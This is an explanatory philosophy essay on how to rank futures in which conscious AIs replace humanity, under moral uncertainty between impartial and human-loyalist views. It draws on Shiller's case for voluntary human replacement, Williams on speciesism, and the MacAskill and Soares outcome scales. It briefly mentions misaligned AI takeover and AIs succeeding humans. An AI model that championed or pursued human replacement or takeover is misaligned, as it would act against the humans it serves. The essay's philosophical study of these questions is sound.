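# Ranking worlds in which conscious AI replaces humans, under moral uncertainty

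## What is being ranked, and why do people disagree about it?

Human replacement by conscious AI is a possible future in which humanity ends and artificial minds that can feel take its place. How people rank this future depends on what they think matters. If only welfare matters, and it matters equally in any mind, a universe full of AIs whose lives go well may be among the best possible outcomes. But if humans have special reason to want humanity to continue, the same universe may be among the worst. Someone who finds some truth in both views still has to decide where to rank it.

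Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had roughly this argument at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013, according to an extract in TIME from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk. Musk worried that AI systems might replace humans and leave the species irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines one day surpassed humans in intelligence, or even in consciousness, since that would just be the next step in evolution. Musk replied that human consciousness was too precious to lose. Page thought this was sentimental. If a machine could be conscious too, why would its consciousness be worth any less? He called Musk a "specist", and Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

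Musk told a harsher version under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as AI survived (Aaj News, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, 2026). This is only Musk's account. In this version the insult was "speciesist", which *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) defines as someone who cares more about the human species than about a potentially sentient AI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) dates the conversation to 2015, so there may have been two conversations.

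The two versions raise different moral questions. At the party, Page argued that a conscious machine might matter as much as a conscious human. In the courtroom version, AI kills humans, and the story leaves open whether the surviving AI feels anything. Someone could agree with Page's argument and still be appalled by the courtroom version. To isolate the disagreement about replacement itself, we have to assume that the AI is conscious and that it kills no one.

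### Five worlds

Five sample worlds do this.

| World | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Successor world | No humans remain, and a vast number of AIs live lives that are good for them. |
| Shared world | Humans flourish on a small share of cosmic resources, and conscious AIs flourish on the rest. |
| Human-only world | Humans flourish on a modest scale, with few or no conscious AIs. |
| Empty world | Humans are gone and nothing that remains has experiences. |
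| Suffering world | Misery far outweighs happiness, for humans as for everyone else. |

In the Successor world, the AIs really are conscious and live well. Many people doubt that machines could be conscious or live well. Their doubt is about which world an attempt at succession would produce. It gives them a reason to fear ending up in the Empty world, but it doesn't determine how they should rank the Successor world if they were sure of getting it.

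Nobody is killed, either. People have fewer and fewer children, and the last people die of old age. The decline is just as long and gentle in the Empty world. This matters because a humanity that took a million pleasant years to die out would have added a great deal of good in that time, and the comparison should depend on what comes afterwards.

With these things fixed, comparing pairs of worlds isolates particular disagreements. Humans fare the same in the Successor and Empty worlds, so any preference between them has to come from the AIs' lives. In the Shared world, humanity continues, which takes a small share of the resources. The hard comparison is between the Successor world, which has far more welfare, and the Human-only world, which still has humans.

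### Being unsure about morality

Moral uncertainty is doubt that remains when all the relevant facts are known, and it arises in small decisions too. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant, or she could pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do in either case. But she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether it is morally permissible to buy the dinner.

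Suppose Alice's credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, is 0.7 that she may keep the money and 0.3 that she has to give it away. MacAskill and colleagues think their framework would work just as well with vague credences as with exact ones. Each moral theory she takes seriously also gives every option a choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. On the permissive theory, the dinner might be slightly more choiceworthy than the nets, since she would enjoy it. On the demanding theory, the nets might be far more choiceworthy than the dinner. Intuitively, the sizes of these differences should matter along with her credences. Much of the disagreement among methods for moral uncertainty is about whether the sizes can be taken into account.

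Part of the trouble is that some theories only rank the options, while others also fix the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The Celsius scale works like the second kind: it makes it meaningful to say that one rise in temperature is twice another, although its zero and the size of its degree are conventions. Two theories of the second kind can still leave open whether a unit on one equals a unit on the other.

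Alice wants to know which option a rational and conscientious person with her beliefs would prefer. MacAskill and colleagues call this the appropriate option. The answer is easy when every theory she gives any credence to forbids one act and allows another. She should then choose the second, even if the true theory is one she has never considered and it favours the first.

For the five worlds, two moral views replace Alice's two theories. On the impartial view, welfare counts equally whoever has it. The main example is total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On the loyalist view, humans have special reason to want humanity to continue, beyond the welfare at stake. A person's credence is p in the impartial view and 1 minus p in the loyalist view.

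These methods rank options that a person could choose, and nobody chooses a world. The simplest fix is to treat each world as the option of bringing it about for certain. A real decision to build conscious AIs might lead to any of the five worlds, but assuming certainty separates the moral question from the forecasting. How good an outcome is also differs from how strong the reasons are for producing it. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought, points out that one can care about good outcomes without thinking that people should always maximize them by whatever means. Ruling out killing removes most of this difference. The rest comes from the loyalist's special reason to want humanity to continue, which is a reason for humans and which a visitor from another galaxy could acknowledge without sharing. The ranking is therefore one made by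 a human chooser.

### Rank and position

"Near the top" can mean two things. One is rank, which is easy to understand, but we can easily change a world's rank by accident, without making that world any better or worse, when we change how we list the alternatives. If the Successor world is second of five and we split the Suffering world into ten kinds of misery, the Successor world becomes second of fourteen, which sounds much better. If we add a hundred slightly different Shared worlds, each a little better than the Successor world, it falls past hundredth place.

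The other meaning is position, or how far a world is from the best feasible future and from extinction. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill explain how to measure it in *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays in the series. They set the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0. The Empty world counts as extinction in their sense, so it can serve as the zero. Any other future's position is the value of q at which having that future for certain seems as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability q and the Empty world otherwise. If a person would give up a guaranteed Successor world for anything better than a 30% chance of the best future, they place it at 0.3. If a fair coin toss between the best future and the Empty world seems better than the guarantee, the guaranteed world lies below 0.5.

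To place a world worse than the Empty world, such as the Suffering world, we compare the Empty world for certain with a gamble that yields the best future with chance r and the Suffering world otherwise. If the two options are equally good, then r + (1 − r)v = 0, where v is the position of the Suffering world, so v = −r/(1 − r). Someone who needs a 90% chance of the best future before they would risk the Suffering world places it at −9.

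Moral theories can agree on a future's rank but disagree widely about how good it is relative to the other options. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three versions of utilitarianism and four futures. All three versions rank second a "common-sense utopia", roughly a society like today's without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of what people now want. On a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best future, its position is 0.8 under the two versions that cap how much good a future can contain, but 0.0001 under the third, which has no cap. Someone who held the third view would trade a guaranteed common-sense utopia for any gamble with a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of the best future and extinction otherwise.

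Position also makes sense only for views on which any two prospects can be compared consistently. For example, preferences must be transitive, and mixing the same third possibility into both options must not reverse the preference between them. Position is therefore undefined for a loyalist who thinks the end of humanity can't be compared with any amount of AI happiness. A world's position also depends on where the top of the scale is. As MacAskill and Moorhouse recount, cosmologists began to discover around the 1920s that the part of the universe civilization could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On a view without a ceiling on value, that discovery would have lowered the position of any world of a known, fixed size by more than 99.9999999%, though nothing about the world had changed.

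The best feasible future is relative to a moral view: it is roughly a one-in-ten-thousand success by that view's own standards. For the impartial view, it could be a universe with no humans in it, whereas the loyalist's best future is unlikely to exclude them. If a Successor world scores 0.9 on one view and 0.1 on the other, somebody divided evenly between them can't yet average the scores to 0.5, because the two scales may measure different amounts of value.

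### Where earlier rankings put successor worlds

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, drew up a scale of seven outcomes. Its benchmarks concern the reachable universe, the part civilization could get to before the expansion of space or a well-defended alien neighbour stopped it. Soares then estimated how likely each outcome was in several scenarios. The right-hand column below gives his estimates, converted from odds, for a future in which humans never build superintelligent AI and no stronger alien civilization overruns them.

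| Grade | Definition | Soares's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value comes about. | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Falls short of that, but is at least as good as a reachable universe full of glorious, merely human civilizations. | 68% |
| Pretty Good | Worse again, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. | 3% |
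| Conscious Meh | Below Pretty Good and no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of experience in it. | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no experience. | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of the worst. | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows. | near 0 |

Soares called such numbers rough and off the cuff, and he thought humans without superintelligence had only about a 20% chance of staying in control of their part of the universe in the first place. The definitions are more useful than the percentages. They describe positions, so that adding another world to the list moves none of the others. The Empty world is an Unconscious Meh, and the Suffering world is a dystopia of one degree or the other. For anyone who counts AI welfare the way they count human welfare, the Successor world is at least a Conscious Meh.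 It reaches Pretty Good if the AIs fill the reachable universe with lives as good as those of fairly happy people, and it could go higher. The Human-only world fares oddly. If quantity matters, a modest civilization may end up as a Conscious Meh however splendid its members' lives are, because the benchmark above it fills all the space there is. (The humans in Soares's estimate do better because he expected them to spread to the stars.)

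None of Soares's scenarios exactly matches the Successor world. The closest in name is misaligned AI, where a superintelligence takes over with goals that humans would not endorse. Soares expected that to leave a wasteland, but much of his pessimism was about whether anyone would be there to benefit. He guessed, with about 90% confidence, that if hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs were made at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious. That worry does not apply to the Successor world, where we stipulate that the AIs are conscious and live well.

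His remarks about aliens come closer. He suspected that if some random alien species shaped the reachable universe to its own wishes, the result would be better than an empty universe but orders of magnitude worse than what humans of ordinary intelligence would make of it, which puts it close to zero on his scale. His reason was that what is worth having is complicated, and that minds with a different history would probably aim at something else. He wasn't appealing to a preference for one's own kind, and he argued that people should treat digital minds with the same respect as biological ones. A Successor world could fall low on his scale for the same reason, if the AIs were content in some narrow and repetitive way that left out most of what makes a future good.

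The scale takes one set of values at a time. Soares used what he called cosmopolitan values, which extend concern to all sentient beings while keeping a fair share of the future for kinds of enjoyment that began with humans, but other people could use their own. Someone split between the impartial and loyalist views would have to apply the scale twice, and it has no rule for combining the results.

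*Better Futures* settles part of the question by definition. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as an outcome in which the human population goes to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, and they assign that outcome a value of 0. A Successor world with valuable AIs in it therefore doesn't count as extinction, even though every human is gone. They leave the ranking of such a world open, and it could be high, since they allow that a society run by AI systems might reach a near-best future if those systems arrived at the right moral view and acted on it. Elsewhere in the series, MacAskill lists misaligned AI takeover among the futures worth roughly nothing, so the ranking depends heavily on what sort of AI takes over.

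Under this definition, whether humanity's end counts as an extinction depends on whether its successors are morally valuable. That is a moral question, so two people who agree on every fact about a world could disagree about whether an extinction happened in it. A loyalist may also accept that the AIs' lives are valuable and that the world isn't extinct in this sense, but still think something terrible has happened that the word "extinction" no longer covers.

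Like the seven-grade scale, this one measures futures by one moral view at a time. Moorhouse and MacAskill address moral uncertainty separately. If each of their three versions of utilitarianism gets one-third credence, and each assigns 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, the common-sense utopia averages about 0.53. They call this common scale arbitrary and show that other reasonable choices can reverse which of two plans looks better. All three views are utilitarian, so none gives any weight to humanity's survival apart from the welfare involved.

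## How do impartial and loyalist views score these worlds?

Loyalists care whether humanity survives, but they can disagree about whether good AI lives would make up for any of the loss if it didn't, so the loyalist view needs three sets of scores. A mild loyalist thinks the Successor world is better than the Empty world, an indifferent loyalist thinks the two are equally bad, and a hostile loyalist prefers the Empty world.

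| World | Impartial | Mild loyalist | Indifferent loyalist | Hostile loyalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor world | 100 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Shared world | 99 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Human-only world | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Empty world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffering world | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

These numbers are illustrative. The scores in each column are positions multiplied by 100, except that the top of the scale is the favourite of the five worlds instead of the best feasible future. As with positions, scores in different columns can't yet be compared.

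### The impartial scores

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a detailed case for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will one day be able to build minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for friendship. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy for designers to leave out the worst human traits. People age, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly because evolution shaped human bodies for survival.

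Shiller then starts from a principle that many people accept, that it would be wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice also changed who came to exist. Climate change is the standard example. Polluting for our own gain seems wrong, even though the people who suffer in the hotter world couldn't complain that it made them worse off. If we had cut emissions, people would have met and had children at different times, and those who suffer would never have been born.

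Shiller thinks anyone who accepts this principle should also accept that we should greatly benefit future generations when it requires little sacrifice from us. He argues that we can't accept only the first principle on the ground that harming is worse than failing to help, because when a choice determines who exists, no particular person ends up worse off either way. The only remaining objection is to choosing the future with less well-being, and we also do that when we turn down a better future. He adds that most policies with large effects on the far future do both good and harm, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly adopt any of them.

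The last step of the argument is that the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could instead support AIs with better lives. Shiller concludes that once such AIs are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for them. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have the AIs for company. He thinks this would be the good and decent thing for humanity to do, but he doesn't call it a duty, and he allows that people might keep the right to have human children.

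Shiller's argument depends heavily on the condition that helping future generations must require little sacrifice from us. He thinks replacement meets this condition because the last humans could live comfortably. A loyalist would say that he has left out the main sacrifice, the end of humanity. Shiller expects this reply and compares attachment to our species with biases in favour of our own sex or race. So the argument persuades people who already doubt that humanity's survival matters in itself, but it can't settle whether they are right.

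Shiller's principle doesn't depend on total utilitarianism, since he leaves open whether we owe the future more happy people or only happier ones. But a 99-point gap between the Successor and Human-only worlds depends on counting every additional good life, and on how efficiently different minds turn resources into welfare. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have written about "superbeneficiaries", beings that would get far more welfare from the same resources than humans do. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) cites their work in suggesting that humans might, in certain scenarios, be morally obliged to surrender to extinction.

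The scores of 99 for the Shared world and 1 for the Human-only world follow from assuming that humans use 2% of the available resources in both worlds and get half as much welfare from each unit as AIs would. If AIs using all the resources would produce 100 points, humans using 2% produce 1 point, so the Human-only world scores 1. In the Shared world, AIs use the other 98% and add 98 points, so it scores 99. More generally, if humans use a share s of the resources and are e times as efficient as AIs at turning resources into welfare, the Human-only world scores 100se and the Shared world scores 100 − 100s(1 − e).

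The Human-only score depends heavily on how efficient humans are compared with AIs. If they were a thousandth as efficient, it would fall to 0.002. The Shared score is much less sensitive to this, because humans can't waste more than the resources they use. However inefficient they are, the Shared world can't score below 98. If technology could make humans more efficient than AIs, the Shared world would beat the Successor world. Shiller thinks this unlikely. He expects it to be easier to build new minds without humanity's flaws than to fix existing ones, and he points out that even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space.

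Some people think humanity should survive because it makes the world more diverse. Shiller replies that artificial minds could vary far more than humans do, but he also allows that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. Even a modest human population takes up a lot of room on one planet, which is the scale he was writing about, but it would take up almost none of the reachable universe. So the impartial case for replacement is nearly all a case for giving AIs most of the resources. Losing the last humans as well adds one point to the score, but it might lower the score on an impartial view that also valued variety.

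### Is it enough that the AIs flourish?

Suppose the AIs in the Successor world care only about making paper clips, and love doing it. A utilitarian who counts only how good experiences feel has no reason to score this world lower for that. The AIs' enjoyment counts even if paper clips don't matter, just as people's enjoyment of filling stamp albums counts even if stamps don't. On this view, a world's score depends on how many conscious minds it has and how well their lives go, not on whether the AIs share human goals.

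Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that this is enough. According to *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, he argued in a 2018 post that an AI could suffer in ways that should concern us without having preferences we should want to see carried out. People who think of AIs as humanity's children may miss this, because human children usually grow up to share a good deal with their parents. Christiano thinks corporations are a better comparison, because humans create them but they can become powerful while remaining mostly indifferent to people in general.

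He leaves open the possibility that AIs without human goals could be good successors. In a thought experiment, he imagines simulating the evolution of a whole civilization, testing whether it is "nice", and handing over the world if it passes. A civilization might be nice, for example, if it would take the same chance on a civilization it had simulated. The test measures what the successors would do with power, so being happy isn't enough to pass.

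The definition of the Successor world resolves part of Christiano's doubt because it guarantees a vast number of good lives, but it doesn't specify what happens to the rest of the universe. If a trillion contented AIs turned every other galaxy into paper clips, their world would fit the definition but might score less than 1, because nearly all the resources would go to things that nobody experiences. The score of 100 therefore depends on the AIs spending most of their resources on good lives. On views that also require a good life to have worthwhile aims, it depends on the AIs having such aims too.

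### Impartial views that disagree

Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by how well the average life goes. Suppose the average future life is worth 10 in the Successor world and 8 in the Human-only world, and a world with no future lives counts as 0. The Human-only world then scores 80 instead of 1, because its small population no longer counts against it. The Shared world stays near 100, because nearly all its inhabitants are AIs.

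A ceiling on value has a similar effect. If extra lives eventually add very little, a civilization of modest size can achieve most of the maximum value, as *No Easy Eutopia* found for a common-sense utopia. Someone with this view might also give the Human-only world about 80. Replacement would still be an improvement, but a much smaller one.

On views that focus on preventing suffering, the Empty world could come first. Good lives can have pain in them, and a little pain in each of a vast number of lives adds up to a lot, so the Human-only world might beat the Successor world because it is smaller. But if designers removed all suffering from the AIs, the Successor world would tie with the Empty world, and both would beat a human world that still had some suffering. Shiller mentions a stronger version of his thesis, in which artificial minds would replace all animal life as well, and finds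 it about as plausible. One of his reasons is the immense suffering of wild animals, so someone who cares mainly about suffering might prefer the stronger version.

Views that count only people who are alive now barely distinguish four of the five worlds. In a gentle decline, nobody alive today dies prematurely, and neither the AIs nor future humans exist yet. The worlds would differ only in what happens to present people along the way, or in whether they fulfill those people's wishes about what comes after them. For example, a person who badly wants great-grandchildren loses something in the Successor and Empty worlds.

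Even the Empty world's score of 0 depends on the kind of utilitarianism. If satisfied preferences count even without experience, unconscious machines with satisfied preferences could give that world a positive score. The scores in the impartial column are uncapped sums of welfare, on the assumption that welfare requires experience. The 1 for the Human-only world is the most open to dispute, because an average or capped view could raise it to 80 and still be impartial between humans and AIs.

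### The case for loyalty

The best-known defence of favouring humans is probably *The Human Prejudice*, a posthumous essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams. As Christopher Grau explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Williams claimed that humans matter more to us, and that this can be a reason for us to treat them differently. He thought the universe had no point of view from which humans could be important.

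Critics of this attitude, such as Peter Singer, think that being human is only a biological fact, and that morality should be about properties such as sentience or rationality. Williams asked why it should be about those. If they matter because they matter to us, he argued, then being human matters too. If critics replied that these properties are simply better, he suspected them of imagining that our finest qualities are "being cheered on by the universe". He was also unimpressed by the idea of an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering. He thought such an observer would find it unendurable, and that anyone who acted on the observer's feelings would want to annihilate the planet.

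Williams then imagined aliens, wiser and better than humans, who conclude that the universe would be better off without human prejudices, or without humans. He suspected that people who reject any special concern for humans would have to take the aliens' side. Others would resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a cultural group might resist a stronger group that wanted to absorb it. Williams thought the remaining question was "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

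The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could likewise treat race as a reason that needs no further support. He also points out that one can think suffering is bad without believing in any cosmic order. Grau replies that Williams was describing how people actually think. Most racists have offered justifications, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any. Grau grants that other people could have thought differently, but thinks an attitude can be deep in us even if we might have lacked it.

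This answers Savulescu's first objection only in part, because a racist who stopped offering justifications would be no less racist. If concern for suffering and loyalty to humans both rest on what people care about, neither starts with a better justification than the other. That seems like a good reason to give the loyalist view some credence, but it leaves open how strong loyalty is. Grau says he isn't trying to settle how much being human counts, or when.

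Examples of alien invasion also mix loyalty with self-defence. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines aliens who plan to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. It bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans, and asks whether it would be racist for a Native American not to want English colonists to wipe out Native Americans. Surely it wouldn't be. But someone with no loyalty to the human species could still oppose the aliens for planning mass murder. To test loyalty by itself, we would have to imagine that humanity peacefully dwindles and kind aliens move in afterwards. Many people would find that sad, but probably fewer would find it as bad as the invasion.

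Nina Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist* is closer to the peaceful case. She agrees that it would be hard to justify defining value so that only biological humans count. She objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind, which she compares to preferring her family. She wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilized so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She also imagines chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She thinks this is very different from chimps slowly evolving into humans, which she accepts.

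She doesn't object to humans becoming something better if they change very gradually and each generation endorses the next. She might even accept a fast and perfectly faithful simulation of human evolution whose inhabitants later repopulated the world, provided that everyone in it had a life as real as ours. So she seems to be loyal to a line of descent more than to a kind of body. If humans turned into AIs by small steps over thousands of years, she might think humanity had continued. The loyalist scores for the Successor world assume that humans built the AIs and were replaced by them, rather than gradually turning into them.

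One commenter on the essay replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. If evolution gave us a preference, we still have to decide whether to endorse it. Another commenter answered that we can keep the preferences that don't sacrifice our other goals. The first commenter wasn't convinced, because a world full of humans with no room for conscious AIs would have less joy and variety. This objection applies only to loyalists who want humans to have everything. In the Shared world, keeping humanity lowers the score under the impartial view by one point out of a hundred.

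Some loyalists care about the human species over and above the people in it, a view sometimes called human species preservationism. This differs from caring about the people alive today, who would want a cure for ageing as soon as possible. A preservationist might accept a long delay, and many more deaths, in return for a slightly lower risk of extinction.

### How bad is the Successor world for a loyalist?

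Panickssery seems to be a mild loyalist. She writes that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor, which would be pointless if the Successor world were as bad as the Empty world. Williams doesn't settle the matter, but he thought that human sympathy could rightly extend to other animals, and it would be odd if it couldn't also extend to conscious machines.

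Suppose a mild loyalist, who gives the Successor world a score of 20, can either guarantee that world or leave things alone. If she leaves things alone, humanity flourishes with probability c and otherwise leaves an Empty world behind. That option is worth 100c, so she should choose the successors only if humanity's chance of flourishing is below 20%. "Nearly inevitable" sounds like a much smaller chance than that. Someone who would choose the successors only once humanity's chance had fallen to 5% gives the Successor world a score of 5.

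The indifferent loyalist gives AI happiness no value once humanity is gone. This view is harsh, because it implies that the last human would have no reason to press a button that would fill a lifeless universe with happy AIs. But it is a useful central case because it leaves the value of the AIs' lives entirely to the impartial view, so someone split between the two views doesn't count those lives twice.

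The hostile loyalist would want to stop the last human from pressing the button. A gentle decline involves no conquest, and if humans freely choose it, it is hard to say who betrayed whom, so the most natural reasons for hostility seem not to apply. The remaining motive may resemble that of a family that would rather let its house fall down than see strangers live in it. A score of −20 means that the hostile loyalist would risk the Successor world, rather than accept a guaranteed Empty world, only if the chance of getting the Human-only world were at least one in six. This is the hardest of the three loyalist verdicts to defend once we assume that the AIs are conscious, live well and have killed nobody, but the table includes it because people may feel it anyway.

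### Can loyalty be a number?

If your child and someone else's are drowning and you can save only one, you have a special reason to save yours, and the other child's parent has a special reason to save theirs. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative because they depend on who is acting. Loyalty to humanity seems to be one of them. Replying to a comment, Panickssery says she values her family more than yours, but that it would be weird to tell you to prefer hers too.

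A loyalist can therefore agree that the Successor world is better from a neutral standpoint, if there is such a thing, and still refuse to bring it about. An AI with the same kind of loyalty to AIs might give the Successor world 100 and the Human-only world 0, and neither the AI nor the human loyalist would be making a mistake. We can still use numbers as long as they measure choiceworthiness for a human chooser, but how we ask people for them matters. Their answers might be closer to the impartial column if we ask how good each world would be than if we ask which world they would choose for humanity.

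Agent-relative reasons often permit us to favour someone without requiring it. You may pay for your own child's piano lessons instead of giving the money to a stranger's child, but giving it away wouldn't be wrong. If loyalty to humanity is only a permission, a loyalist has no grounds to object to a generation that freely chooses the Successor world. That position barely conflicts with Shiller, who says that people may have a right to go on having human children. The loyalist scores make the stronger assumption that humans have much more reason to choose the Human-only world.

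Other loyalists may find even this too weak and think of loyalty as a constraint, a rule against doing something however much good it would do. Many people think a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five others with the organs, and some would say the same if it saved five million. If ending humanity is wrong in this way, no finite score for the Successor world is low enough. Infinite scores don't help much, because then even a 1% credence in the loyalist view would determine every choice that affected humanity's survival.

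We could instead compare worlds first by whether humanity continues and use welfare only to break ties. This would rank the Suffering world, a universe of misery that has humans in it, above the Successor world, where everyone is happy but there are no humans. A loyalist who can't accept that ranking is already weighing humanity's survival against something else.

The constraint may be better understood as forbidding certain acts than as ranking worlds. It would then rule out deliberately steering humanity towards extinction, whether AIs or nothing came next. In a slow decline, though, it is hard to identify a forbidden act, because millions of couples have one child or none and no single couple ends humanity. The constraint would apply most clearly to a government or movement that set out to bring the decline about, which is roughly what Shiller recommends. The table assumes that loyalty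 can be weighed, and a strict loyalist might reject the table for that reason alone.

### The other loyalist scores

Loyalists give the Human-only world 100 because humanity survives and flourishes there. They give the Shared world 90. Its humans flourish too, but they are a tiny minority among minds that control nearly everything, and a loyalist might reasonably want humanity to have a larger part in the future.

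How much this matters depends on what loyalists are loyal to. A commenter on Panickssery's essay proposed giving everything within a billion light years to people with an ordinary idea of a good world, and the rest of the universe to people with vast impartial ambitions. If the reachable universe extends about ten billion light years, as another commenter suggested, the inner region has about a thousandth of its volume. The impartial view would lose at most a tenth of a point, and humans would have far more space than they have ever needed. A loyalist who only wants humanity to survive and do well could give this world 100, whereas one who thinks humans should be in charge of the future might give it 50. No division of territory would settle every disagreement, because people care about what happens outside their own region.

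The mild loyalist's score of 90 for the Shared world is especially hard to justify. If AI lives are worth 20 points in a universe without humans, nearly as many AI lives would presumably be worth nearly 20 points in a universe with them. The Shared world would then score almost 120 on a scale where the Human-only world scores 100. Rescaling to put the Shared world at 100 would leave the Human-only world at about 84 and the Successor world at about 17. To keep the Shared world at 90, the mild loyalist has to think that living in the shadow of AIs takes away about 30 points. By the same reasoning, the hostile loyalist should give the Shared world about 80. Using 90 in all three columns keeps things simple, but 90 is the loyalist score that is easiest to dispute, apart from whether the Successor world should score above or below zero.

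The Suffering world gets −100 on every view, including loyalist ones, because loyalists who want humanity to continue don't necessarily want it to continue in agony. With that score, a fair coin toss between the favourite world and the Suffering world is no worse than the Empty world, but many people would turn the coin toss down. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering might score the Suffering world at −900 or lower. A lower score wouldn't change choices among the other four worlds, unless the method for combining the views depends on the full range of scores.

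## What follows from each view's order of preference alone?

Scores in different columns of the table can't yet be compared, but each column still ranks the five worlds. The impartial ranking, from best to worst, is Successor, Shared, Human-only, Empty, Suffering. All three loyalists put the Human-only world first, the Shared world second and the Suffering world last. They disagree only about how the Successor world compares with the Empty world.

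### Where the views agree

A person should prefer one option to another if it is better on at least one view she gives some credence to and no worse on any of the others. MacAskill and colleagues call this principle Dominance, and it applies however she divides her credence among those views.

By this principle, the Successor world beats the Suffering world at every value of p, since it scores higher in all four columns. It also beats the Empty world if the loyalist is mild, because both views rank it higher. If the loyalist is indifferent between those two worlds, even a 1% credence in the impartial view is enough to rank the Successor world higher. If the loyalist is hostile, the two views conflict and Dominance no longer applies.

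A single unlikely view can also block a dominance argument. Someone who thinks the mild loyalist is almost certainly right, but gives the hostile loyalist a 1% chance of being right, can't use dominance to rank the Successor world above the Empty world. Even ranking the Successor world above the Suffering world by dominance requires leaving out the strict loyalist who puts any world with humans above any world without them.

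The Shared and Human-only worlds rank above the Empty and Suffering worlds in every column. So unless the loyalist is hostile, the Successor world comes third or higher, the Empty world fourth, and the Suffering world last. Dominance doesn't rank any of the top three worlds above another, because the loyalist puts them in the reverse of the impartial order.

The Shared world comes close to dominating the Successor world. Every loyalist strongly prefers it, and on the impartial view it scores 99 while the Successor world scores 100. But Dominance depends only on how each view orders the worlds, so even a one-point gap rules it out. If humans used a billionth of all resources instead of 2%, the gap would almost vanish, but the Successor world would still rank higher on the impartial view and the Shared world still wouldn't dominate it.

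### Following the likeliest theory

We could settle the order of the top three worlds by following only the moral theory that seems most likely to be true. Philosophers call this My Favourite Theory. If p is above 50%, the Successor world comes first. If p is below 50%, the Human-only world comes first and the Successor world is third at best. The Shared world never comes first, because it isn't first on either view.

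Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already behave this way. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to follow that theory. They also avoid having to compare a unit of value on one theory with a unit on another.

The simplest version has trouble with ties. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either view, he is permitted to try to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. The simplest version also has trouble when the favourite theory has no preference. Someone with 70% credence in the indifferent loyalist view could choose the Empty world over the Successor world, even though she gives no credence to any view that ranks the Empty world higher.

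Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, amended it to deal with both problems. When two theories tie for favourite, John can't switch to the one he has just violated. When the favourite theory is indifferent, the second favourite decides, so the person in the other example has to choose the Successor world.

Deciding what counts as one theory is harder. Suppose someone has 40% credence in the impartial view and 20% in each of the three loyalist views. If the loyalist views are separate theories, the impartial view is her favourite and the Successor world comes first, although she is 60% confident that the Human-only world is better. If we also split the impartial view into three equally likely versions of utilitarianism, each gets about 13%, so the loyalist views become her favourites and the Human-only world comes first. Newberry and Ord (2021) give a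 similar example in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. A person with 10% credence in egoism and 9% in each of ten versions of utilitarianism has to follow egoism, even though she is 90% sure that egoism is wrong.

Gustafsson and Torpman proposed treating two theories as one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. The three loyalists agree about which of the five worlds is best but disagree about the choice between the Successor and Empty worlds, so anyone who might face that choice has to count them separately. If the three are equally likely, the Successor world then comes first whenever p is above 25%.

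MacAskill and colleagues object that this rule would leave most people with a favourite theory they hardly believe. They describe Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she divides 98% of her credence among 98 versions of the view. The other 2% goes to utilitarianism, which makes it her favourite theory. She has to follow it even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism imply that she shouldn't.

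Gustafsson still thinks this objection fails. If Tracy's 98 theories obviously belong together, there must be a correct way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. If critics are instead adding up the credence behind each option, they are using a different method, which has its own problems. He also suggests that a theory may deserve some disadvantage if it depends on an arbitrary number, such as how much extra weight to give the worse off.

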